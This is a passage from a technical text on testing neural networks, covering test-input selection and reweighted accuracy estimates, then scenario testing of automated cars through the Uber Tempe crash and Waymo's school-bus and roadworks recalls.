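- *Distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA) divides the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Suppose the recogniser reads a scan as a 7. If the nearest training 7 is at distance 6 and the nearest other digit at distance 3, the DSA is 2. If the distances are 2 and 8, it is 0.25.
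- *Likelihood-based surprise adequacy* (LSA) estimates how densely the training examples of the predicted class are packed around the input. It is the negative logarithm of that density, so it is high in sparse regions.
- *Mahalanobis distance surprise adequacy* (MDSA) measures the distance from the average training example of the predicted class, adjusted for how much that class varies in each direction.

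All three require the training data and access to the network's neurons, whereas DeepGini needs only the output probabilities.

### Combining uncertainty and variety

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, use geometric diversity to keep near-duplicates out of the selection. Their method looks for a set of inputs with both a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity:

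1. Draw 700 random sets, each as large as the labelling budget.
2. Combine pairs of sets. Sort each set by DeepGini score, cut both at a random point and join the two high-scoring parts.
3. In some of the new sets, take the 2% of inputs with the lowest DeepGini scores and replace the half of them that adds least to the set's diversity.
4. Keep the best sets and repeat for 300 generations.
5. Among the sets that no other set beats on both scores, choose the one closest to an imaginary set with the best value of each.

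The published formula for closeness, used in the last step, doesn't put the two scores on a common scale. With ten classes, an average DeepGini score cannot exceed 0.9, while the paper's two example sets of four images differ by 5 in geometric diversity. Unless the software rescales the scores first, the final choice depends almost entirely on diversity.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on six combinations of a network and an image collection. They counted each cluster of similar failures as one fault and measured the faults each method found as a percentage of the most it could have found within the labelling budget. With 100 labels, DeepGD found 47% on average, compared with 44% for choosing the inputs with the lowest confidence, 42% for DeepGini, 30% for DSA and 12% for random selection. No other method consistently came second.

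Most of that gain over random selection comes from using uncertainty, since picking the inputs with the lowest confidence does nearly as well. The remaining three points may also overstate DeepGD's advantage, because its diversity score and the clusters again rely on the same image features.

DeepGD is also slow, because it calculates geometric diversity for so many candidate sets. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DeepGD, propose a faster measure. It uses a model such as CLIP to identify concepts in each image and measures how varied those concepts are. Selection with this measure was more than a thousand times faster than with other diversity-based methods, but the study evaluated the selected images only as data for further training.

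### Correcting a sample rich in failures

Reweighting corrects for an uneven split of tests between classes. It also works for a sample rich in failures, as long as every input had a known chance of being selected.

Suppose a tester divides a pool of 1,000 scans into 100 with high DeepGini scores and 900 others. The tester has 50 randomly chosen scans from each group labelled, and finds 20 failures in the high-scoring group and 1 in the other. The raw failure rate is 21%. But each labelled scan in the first group stands for 2 scans in the pool, and each one in the second group stands for 18. The estimated number of failures in the pool is 20 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 58, so the corrected failure rate is 5.8%.

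This is an instance of the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ.

Here *N* is the size of the pool, the sum runs over the labelled inputs, *y*ᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that the sample includes input *i*. The estimate is unbiased because a failing input adds 1/*π*ᵢ with probability *π*ᵢ, so it adds 1 on average.

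The correction works only if every input has some chance of selection. If a tester labels only the 200 inputs with the highest DeepGini scores, the rest of the pool has no chance of selection, and no weighting can recover its failure rate. The table compares four ways to allocate 100 labels across the pool of 1,000 inputs, assuming true failure rates of 40% in the uncertain group and 2% in the other.

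| Allocation of 100 labels | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 6 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 28 uncertain, 72 others (Neyman's rule) | 13 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 50 uncertain, 50 others | 21 | 1.8 percentage points |
| 100 uncertain | 40 | No estimate for the whole pool |

The equal split finds more than three times as many failures as random selection and also gives a better estimate. The tester has to choose between finding failures and estimating well only when the allocation becomes extreme.

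However, the estimate depends heavily on the single failure in the larger group. If the tester had found none there, the estimate would have been 4.0%, and with two it would have been 7.6%. The problem is worse for methods that give each input its own selection probability in proportion to its score. Suppose an input with a very low score has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being selected from a pool of 10,000. If the sample includes it and the network fails on it, that one failure adds 20 percentage points to the estimate. The *Hájek estimator* limits such jumps by dividing by the sum of the weights 1/*π*ᵢ instead of *N*, but introduces a small bias.

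### Fifteen methods and three aims

Researchers had usually tested each selection method only on the aim it was built for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 methods, including random selection, on all three aims. They used 13 networks that recognise handwritten digits, classify film reviews, detect malicious Android apps or steer a car. They set budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, and most of the published results are averages over these four budgets, whose mean is 125 labels.

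They also changed the pools. In 17 of the 30 settings the pool differed from the original test data. Some of these pools included corrupted inputs or adversarial examples, and the others had one of three kinds of shift:

- *Natural* shift brings in inputs from another source, such as reviews of products instead of films.
- *Temporal* shift brings in newer inputs, here Android apps from 2018 and 2019 for a detector trained on apps from 2017.
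- *Label* shift changes how common each answer is, for example by making 34% of the digits zeros.

The rankings depended heavily on the aim but hardly at all on the kind of pool. The table shows averages over the 22 settings with classifiers.

| Method | Failures found in 125 labels | Error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | 73.1 percentage points |
| DeepGini | 59 | 35.9 percentage points |
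| Geometric diversity | 16 | 2.2 percentage points |
| Random selection | 16 | 2.0 percentage points |

DSA was in the best statistical group for finding failures in 21 of the 22 settings. Random selection had the lowest average error for estimating accuracy, ahead of two measures of diversity. All four methods designed to estimate accuracy did worse than random selection on the classifiers, and one, DeepEST, was off by 22.7 points.

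The errors in the last column are weak evidence of how well each method could estimate accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs, apparently without reweighting. A sample in which 105 of 125 inputs fail gives an accuracy of 16%, which makes the network look terrible. DeepEST deliberately selects inputs that are likely to fail and then corrects for that selection, so leaving out the correction omits half of the method. The errors still show that the raw accuracy of a selected sample can be misleading.

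The selection methods differed little in how much they helped retraining. On the classifiers, retraining on inputs selected by *k*-multisection coverage raised accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 4.3 for geometric diversity and 4.2 for a clustering method called PACE. PACE led on the steering networks, with a gain of 5.3. Over all 30 settings, random selection gained 4.0 points, less than half a point behind the best method. Most of the improvement came from pools with adversarial inputs. Where the network already suited the pool, retraining often left its performance unchanged or made it worse.

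DSA was the best method for finding failures but the worst for retraining, with an average loss of 0.3 points. On the newer Android apps, the losses were 23 and 28 points. A likely reason is that the researchers preferred to retrain the malware detectors on the selected apps alone. When nearly all of those apps are failures, the retraining data contains almost none of the ordinary cases the network used to get right.

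The steering networks don't output probabilities, so DeepGini and DSA could not be applied to them in the study. Selecting inputs by neuron coverage found the most failures, 66 in 125 labelled inputs, compared with 38 for random selection. This is an unusually good result for neuron coverage, which found only 9 failures on the classifiers, compared with 16 for random selection. The steering figures are averages over 11 definitions of failure, ranging from any error in the angle to an error of more than 25 degrees. Almost every picture is a failure if any error counts.

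### Doubts about the best method

DSA's results on film reviews look too good. The networks label each review "positive" or "negative", so the most uncertain inputs have probabilities near 0.5, and a network whose probabilities are about right should fail on about half of them. DeepGini's selections from the original reviews had failure rates of 48% to 55%, as expected, but DSA's had failure rates of 93% to 99%. If someone could identify reviews that a network almost always gets wrong, they could classify those reviews almost perfectly by reversing the network's answers.

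One possible explanation is that the software measured DSA from the true class of each review instead of the predicted class. The selection would then have used the labels it was supposed to do without. Readers can't tell from the published results whether this happened, but Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the recommendation to use DSA for finding failures is less secure than DSA's lead suggests. In the DeepGD study, DSA found fewer faults than DeepGini in all six combinations with a budget of 100 labels.

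A large number of failures may also come from very few faults. In another experiment on film reviews, with 500 to 1,000 labels, DSA found 610 failures on average, which formed fewer than 3 clusters. DAT selects uncertain inputs from those that resemble the training data and random inputs from the rest. It found 193 failures in about 17 clusters.

### Testing whether clusters are distinct faults

Zhang and colleagues used retraining to check whether each cluster of failures is a distinct fault. For each dataset they picked three clusters at random, retrained a network on 85% of the inputs in one cluster, and measured the improvement on the remaining 15% and on all other clusters.

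| Dataset | Improvement on the same cluster | Improvement on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67 points | 21 points |
| Steering | 87 points | 19 points |
| Android apps | 81 points | 32 points |
| Film reviews | 79 points | 16 points |

The results suggest that the clusters are relevant to repair, but the researchers go too far in concluding that each cluster is a unique fault. Retraining on one cluster also fixed between a sixth and a third of the failures in the others, so some causes overlap. Retraining tends to help most on inputs that resemble the new examples, so even an arbitrary group of similar inputs might have passed this test. A stronger test would split one cluster in two and check whether retraining on one half fixes the other half just as well.

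Some of the cluster counts are also wrong. For one malware detector, the published results list an average of zero failures but 5.25 clusters of failures for one method, which is impossible. Two settings with different film-review pools have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods. The failure counts are a safer basis for comparing methods, even though cluster counts are closer to what a developer wants to know.

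### From images to code

Most evidence on test selection comes from images. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated the comparison on 17 language models that classify computer code. Three are trained to detect whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), five to detect security vulnerabilities, and nine to detect *technical debt*, which here means code that its developers have flagged as needing later work. The models are small by current standards, and their accuracy ranges from 42% to 99%.

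The study separated the score from the way a tester uses it. It combined seven scores, including confidence, DeepGini and the three kinds of surprise, with 12 sampling strategies, and compared the combinations with simple random sampling. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, the researchers reweighted each sample according to how they drew it. They repeated every experiment 30 times.

The best strategy for estimating accuracy was KCenterHT, which divides the pool into groups with similar scores:

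1. Calculate a score, such as LSA, for every input.
2. Choose one input as a centre, then keep adding the input whose score is furthest from all the centres so far.
3. Put every other input in the group of the centre with the closest score.
4. Label a random sample from each group, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of the pool.

DeepEST instead picks inputs one at a time, favouring high scores and similarity to earlier picks, with some random picks mixed in. The table gives the typical error of the accuracy estimate and the number of failures found with 200 labels. The ranges cover the seven scores.

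| Task | Simple random sampling | KCenterHT | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones: error | 2.5 points | 1.9–2.3 points | 4.9–5.9 points |
| Clones: failures | 41 | 39–42 | 63–88 |
| Technical debt: error | 3.4 points | 2.1–3.0 points | 4.9–8.8 points |
| Technical debt: failures | 80 | 79–80 | 84–119 |
| Vulnerabilities: error | 3.4 points | 2.8–3.3 points | 8.4–9.6 points |
| Vulnerabilities: failures | 77 | 76–77 | 71–95 |

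KCenterHT gave better estimates than random sampling with every score on all three tasks, but it did not find more failures. A similar strategy, D²Strat, did almost as well. DeepEST found more failures in nearly every case, but its estimates were worse even with the correction.

The gain in accuracy is modest. The error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so reducing it from 3.4 to 3.1 points takes about 240 random labels instead of 200. On clones, going from 2.5 to 2.1 takes about 280. KCenterHT therefore saves roughly 40 to 80 labels on those tasks. Calculating the scores took about two and a half minutes per 1,000 inputs for a typical model, which is worthwhile when a security analyst spends ten minutes on each label but hardly so when a clerk spends two seconds.

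Reweighting can also produce large errors. When Asgari and colleagues sampled clones in proportion to their DeepGini scores and applied the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the typical error was 34.9 points. The Hájek estimator reduced it to 6.3 points with the same sampling design, still more than twice the error of simple random sampling. A likely cause is that the most confident inputs had a very small chance of selection and therefore very large weights.

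DeepEST and a strategy called RHC-Sampling ranked highest overall for finding failures early. RHC-Sampling is more likely to pick high-scoring inputs and never picks the same one twice. With DSA as the score, it found 97 failures among the clones, compared with 41 for random sampling, but on vulnerabilities the same combination found 68, compared with 77 for random sampling. Confidence and margin were the most reliable scores. On technical debt, the best strategy was MCUCB, an adaptive method that shifts labels towards groups where it has already found failures. With DSA, it found 126 failures, compared with 80 for random sampling.

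Asgari and colleagues compare these results mainly with DeepSample, a 2024 study of image classifiers by Antonio Guerriero and colleagues. The two studies largely agree on finding failures. For both images and code, DeepEST and RHC-Sampling are among the best strategies for finding failures, and low confidence is among the best signals. Both studies also find that the best strategy depends on whether the tester wants failures or an estimate.

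The findings about estimation carry over less well from images to code. On images, simple random sampling was often among the best strategies, and DSA was the best score. On code, random sampling did worse than KCenterHT and D²Strat, and LSA and MDSA were the most reliable scores across budgets. However, nobody had tried KCenterHT or D²Strat for test selection on images, so they may have done better because they are better sampling methods, not because the task was code. Running both on the image classifiers from DeepSample would show which explanation is right.

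This also helps to explain why the two 2026 studies seem to disagree about random selection. Zhang and colleagues found that no other method estimates a classifier's accuracy better on average, while Asgari and colleagues found two strategies that do. Random selection is hard to beat if the tester uses the sample's raw accuracy as the estimate. Dividing the pool into groups by a score can give a better estimate, provided the tester weights the groups correctly.

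Neither study covers models that write code. A generated program is a long sequence with no single probability for the whole answer, and many different programs can be correct for the same task, so both the scores and the definition of failure would need to change.

### Confident errors

Selection by uncertainty assumes that a network's top probability is lower when it is wrong. Suppose the recogniser reads crossbarred sevens as fours with a probability of 0.98. Their DeepGini score is about 0.04, the same as for thousands of easy digits, so the tester never sees them. These failures may be the most harmful in practice, because an office that sends only doubtful scans to a clerk would not catch them.

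Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks*, tested selection methods on data chosen to include inputs that a network gets wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. A method misses failures of the first kind and uses up labels on correct answers of the second kind. The failures that the methods found, as a share of the most they could have found within the labelling budget, fell by up to 86.85%.

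That figure is a worst case on data selected to defeat the methods. A normal pool will contain a mixture, but a tester can't tell from the scores how many confident errors are in it. Hu and colleagues also found that methods for estimating accuracy can do worse than random selection if they use an unsuitable layer of the network, which a tester can't directly detect without labels.

Recalibrating the network does not solve the problem. The usual technique makes all the probabilities less extreme by the same rule, so they match the actual failure rate better on average. The order of the inputs stays the same when there are two possible answers, and usually changes little when there are ten. Both the crossbarred sevens and the easy digits would get lower probabilities.

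A score that doesn't rely on the output probabilities can help. DATIS, a method by Li and colleagues described by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, finds the training examples closest to an input and compares their labels with the model's prediction. If the recogniser outputs "4" and most of the neighbours are sevens, the score is high, however confident the recogniser is. But DATIS measures distance using the network's own internal values. If the training set contains hardly any crossbarred sevens, the nearest neighbours of a new one may well be fours, and DATIS will give it a low score even though the recogniser has misread it.

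Labelling a random sample of the inputs the network is confident about is the only check that doesn't depend on the network. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 scans have low DeepGini scores and the tester uses 100 of the 200 labels on them. If none of the 100 is a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% with 95% confidence, so there could still be up to 270 failures among the 9,000. If one is a failure, such as a misread crossbarred seven, the tester can search the pool for similar scans and label those next. These extra labels show how far the weakness extends, but the tester should leave them out of the accuracy estimate because those scans were chosen in response to a failure.

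## Automated driving: rare scenarios and scenarios nobody listed

A tester who draws inputs from a pool can find only the kinds of failure that the pool contains, and some dangerous traffic situations are missing from every recording. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

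### How the software classified a pedestrian

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
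| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as standing still. When it classed her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in, as vehicles do.

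The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not consider jaywalking. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but it could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

With 1.2 seconds left, the car could not stop in time. Uber had limited how quickly the software could increase braking, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up. Braking at once could have taken only about 8 mph off the car's 43 mph. The software instead held off for a second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. The operator was looking down, towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

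Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its records since September 2016 list no earlier collision in which a test car hit a pedestrian. The drives were not independent tests of unchanging software, because the software kept changing and operators could take over before a failure became a collision. Even if they had been, the rule of three would only put the chance of such a collision below about 1 in 17,000 per drive, which would still allow about three such collisions, possibly fatal, in the next 50,000 drives.

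### Known and unknown hazards

Nothing in the car had broken, and the system reported no sensor faults. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with dangers of this kind, which arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

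| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Test to confirm that the system copes | Harmless, but the developer can't be sure of that |
| Hazardous | Improve the system or restrict its use, then test again | Search for these scenarios so that they become known |

The developer's task is to reduce the share of hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests written from a list can address only the known ones.

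It is debatable whether the Tempe crash involved a known or an unknown scenario. Everybody knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and roughly three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen away from intersections, but under this standard a scenario is unknown if the developer's analysis leaves it out. However, the NTSB faulted Uber for mismanaging an "anticipated" risk from the system's limitations, which suggests that some people at the company knew about those limitations. If so, the hazard was known and the company failed to act on it.

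Whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the software version. After the crash, Uber changed its software to include jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. An update can also make a harmless scenario hazardous.

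The standard does not specify how to find the unknown scenarios. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) note that the standard requires data that approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. They propose listing the kinds of defect that matter, measuring how well the test data address each one, and adding data until every measure reaches its target. They keep the additions that lower the system's score, because these reveal weaknesses. They use one of the measures to find missing combinations of conditions. This can produce combinations such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so someone still has to judge which are likely enough to collect.

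### From a sentence to a single run

Testers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, a scheme that Till Menzel and colleagues set out in 2018. The Tempe crash could give rise to these:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| *Functional scenario*: a sentence | At night, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle crosses a wide road away from any crosswalk, in front of the car. |
| *Logical scenario*: parameters with ranges | Car's speed 25 to 45 mph; walking speed 0.5 to 2 metres per second; crossing angle 60° to 120°; distance when she enters the road 30 to 120 metres |
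| *Concrete scenario*: one value for each parameter | 44 mph; 1.4 metres per second; 90°; 100 metres |

A simulator can only run a concrete scenario. With ten values for each of the four parameters, this one sentence produces 10,000 runs. The ranges are like the bins of an operational design domain, but they also describe how events unfold over time.

Volvo, which built the car, ran a small experiment of this kind for the NTSB. The car had Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

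The 17 out of 20 is not a success rate for real traffic, because the variations weren't weighted by how often they occur. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors, so it could not show whether real sensors would have recognised a person with a bicycle in the dark. Uber's engineers had changed their software after studying this crash, so one successful run in their simulation shows that the change works in that scenario but is little evidence about slower pedestrians or other angles.

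A *scenario catalogue* is a collection of functional or logical scenarios. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to measure its coverage, both from earlier work by De Gelder and colleagues. One measures how much of the operating domain the recorded scenarios cover. The other measures how much of the driving data fits the catalogue's categories, which can reveal events that nobody listed.

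Braat and colleagues adapted the first measure to training data. If a kind of scene occurs *c* times and the developer wants at least *n* examples, its coverage is

min(*n*, *c*)/*n*,

so 30 examples out of a desired 100 give 0.3. They sorted about 250,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore by nine patterns, such as driving on a straight road, approaching a pedestrian crossing or following another vehicle.

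None of the nine patterns describes a pedestrian away from a crossing. A scene like the one in Tempe would count as driving on a straight road, which is among the most common things a car does, and its coverage would be close to 1. Braat and colleagues call their patterns a minimal set, but any catalogue can have this problem if its categories are broad enough to include an unfamiliar event. The counts also overstate variety, because the scenes are half a second apart and a one-minute wait at a crossing adds 120 of them.

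### Searching for the most likely failure

Real driving is a slow way to find rare failures. In the United States, human drivers have a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016, in line with the rule of three, that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where they can make rare events happen.

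*Adaptive stress testing* searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Ritchie Lee and colleagues developed it for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, and in 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crosswalk. At each time step, the algorithm chooses *disturbances*, such as a pedestrian speeding up or an error in a sensor's reading. The system under test reacts, and the algorithm receives a reward:

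- 0 if the run has reached a failure, such as a collision
- −α − β*d* if time has run out without a failure, where *d* measures how far the run was from one, such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian
- log *p*(*a*) at every other step, where *p*(*a*) is the probability of the disturbance *a* under the tester's model of normal traffic

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most likely path to a failure, provided that α is large enough. If α is too small, a sequence in which everyone behaves normally earns a higher total reward, even after the penalty for not reaching a failure. The β*d* term guides the search before it has found any failure, much as the margins in DeepJanus do.

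If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, a deviation of *z* standard deviations lowers the reward by *z*²/2. Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision either by deviating by 4 standard deviations once or by 2 standard deviations twice. The first option lowers the reward by 8 and the second by 4, so the algorithm favours the second, which is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. A search that only minimised distance might instead make the pedestrian sprint into the side of the car.

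Koren and colleagues compared a tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer simulator runs. But Anthony Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that adaptive stress testing tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They changed the reward to favour failures that the car was responsible for and that differed from earlier ones.

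The method does not give a failure rate, because the most likely path is only one of many, and the others could together contribute far more risk. The likelihoods also come entirely from the tester's model. If that model keeps pedestrians on crosswalks, jaywalking has probability zero and the search will never produce it.

### Making dangerous encounters frequent

*Importance sampling* can estimate the failure rate as well as find failures. The tester makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator, then gives each run a weight that corrects for this, as with a biased sample of labels. If ordinary traffic produces run *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the altered simulator produces it with probability *q*(*x*), the estimate from *n* runs is

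crash rate = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once in 10,000 encounters, and the system crashes in 5% of those cases. The crash rate from this cause is then 5 in a million encounters. If the simulator produces such a cut-in once in 10 encounters, each cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. A thousand runs then contain about 100 cut-ins and 5 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is 5 × 0.001/1,000, which is also 5 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need a million runs to produce 5 crashes on average, 1,000 times as many.

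Deciding which events to make more frequent is difficult, because a dangerous encounter may depend on several cars over many seconds. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan addressed this by training a neural network to control when surrounding cars make risky manoeuvres. The network can learn nothing from most moments in ordinary driving, since no collision would follow whatever the other cars did. The researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, a technique they called dense reinforcement learning.

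The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. To check for bias, the researchers also simulated ordinary traffic without the risky manoeuvres, and the two estimated crash rates agreed. They then tested a real self-driving car on a highway track and an urban track, feeding simulated traffic into its software so that nobody was in danger.

The agreement shows that the weights work. It is much weaker evidence about real driving, because both simulations used the same model of how people drive. If that model makes sudden cut-ins half as common as they are on real roads, both crash rates will be too low.

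An unbiased method can also give misleading results when failures occur in unexpected places. Suppose the system in the example also crashes in 1 in 100,000 ordinary encounters, for an unrelated reason. The true crash rate is then about 15 in a million, but 1,000 runs have less than a 1% chance of including one of these extra crashes, so the tester will nearly always report about 5 in a million. If one does appear, its weight of about 1.1 raises the estimate to more than 1,000 in a million. Running some ordinary simulations alongside the accelerated ones would give a better chance of noticing such crashes.

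### Estimating what a catalogue lacks

A simulator can only vary what somebody has put into it, so testers also need to know how many scenario types are missing from the catalogue. In 2019, Florian Hauer and colleagues approached this question using the *coupon collector's problem*, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a series. Here a packet is a recorded scenario and a coupon is a scenario type.

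If there are *N* types and all are equally common, the expected number of recordings needed to see them all is

*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*).

For 100 types, this comes to 519 recordings on average. The first 50 types take about 69 of those recordings, and the last type takes 100.

Real scenario types vary in frequency, and the rarest ones determine how long recording must continue. Suppose there are 100 types, and each occurs in at least 1 of every 10,000 scenarios. The probability of missing a particular type in *n* recorded scenarios is at most (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. About 76,000 recorded scenarios are enough to bring the chance of missing any of the 100 types below 5%. The calculation requires the number of types, including those nobody has seen, and a lower limit on how common each one is. A developer who assumes 100 types when there are 150 will stop too early.

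The *Good-Turing estimate* avoids this assumption. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next recording belongs to a new type as

*N*₁/*n*,

where *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in *n* recordings. If 30 of 1,000 recorded scenarios belong to types seen once, the next has about a 3% chance of being a new type.

If we remove one of the 1,000 recordings at random, its type will be missing from the other 999 only if that type occurred once. This is true of 30 recordings, so adding the removed recording back to the other 999 would introduce a new type 3% of the time.

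If another 20 types occurred exactly twice, a formula by Warren Esty gives a 95% range of roughly 1.4% to 4.6% for the chance of a new type. From the same two counts, a method by Anne Chao estimates that at least *N*₁²/(2*N*₂), or about 23, types remain unseen, but there could be far more. The 3% might consist of 30 types that each make up 0.1% of traffic, or 30,000 types that each occur once in a million scenarios. In the first case, a few thousand more recordings would find nearly all of them, while in the second they would make almost no difference.

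The Good-Turing estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The recordings are independent draws. Twenty clips of the same roadworks count as one type seen 20 times, which lowers the estimate without any real gain in knowledge.
- Future driving resembles past driving. Recordings from the school holidays contain few stopped school buses, and recordings from Phoenix contain little snow.
- People or software can reliably assign each recording to one type. If unfamiliar events end up under "straight road", few types will appear only once and the catalogue will look complete.
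- The definitions stay fixed. Splitting "pedestrian crosses" by clothing and walking speed would create many more types seen once, so the 3% has no meaning apart from the way someone drew up the types.

The estimate also includes harmless new types of scenario, such as a horse-drawn carriage that the car follows without difficulty. A developer can use the estimate to decide whether to keep recording, but needs other tests to find out which new types are hazardous.

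### School buses and a software update

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its recent failures happened mostly in scenarios that any catalogue would include. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2018 Uber already gave its test operators a stopped school bus as an example of an event to record.

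In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to Waymo, the software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The problem appeared only after a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car.

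So the hazard came from an old feature combined with a new prediction method. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have passed both before and after the update. To expose the failure, testers had to run the simulation until the bus withdrew its stop arm, and repeat it for the new release even though nobody had changed the rule for buses.

Waymo found the first known case on 22 September by monitoring its cars in use. It linked 12 police citations but no collisions to the problem. It finished installing a fix on 17 November, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations by January. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Any violations before the August release must have had a different cause.

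According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. For the children, this was the same failure as before, but a test of the software alone would miss it, as would a simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly. The test scenario therefore has to include the assistant and the mistakes they could make.

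Five other vehicles also passed that bus illegally. A tester who judged the car by what surrounding traffic usually does might have accepted its behaviour, so the oracle here has to come from traffic law.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

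### Other failures on the road

Freeway roadworks caused another series of recalls. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter construction zones at speed because they either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The Washington Times (2026) lists one case in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five more there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay area on 18 May. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so these 13 cases may involve as few as three cone layouts.

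In November, Waymo issued a further recall over closed freeway lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filings, describes eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more cars entered a closed lane on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then barred the company's cars from its freeways, and that Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

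A second recall that month followed a collision in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong, the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the way ahead looked clear, the car drove off and hit another vehicle. The software had not kept the stop command active while the officer was out of sight.

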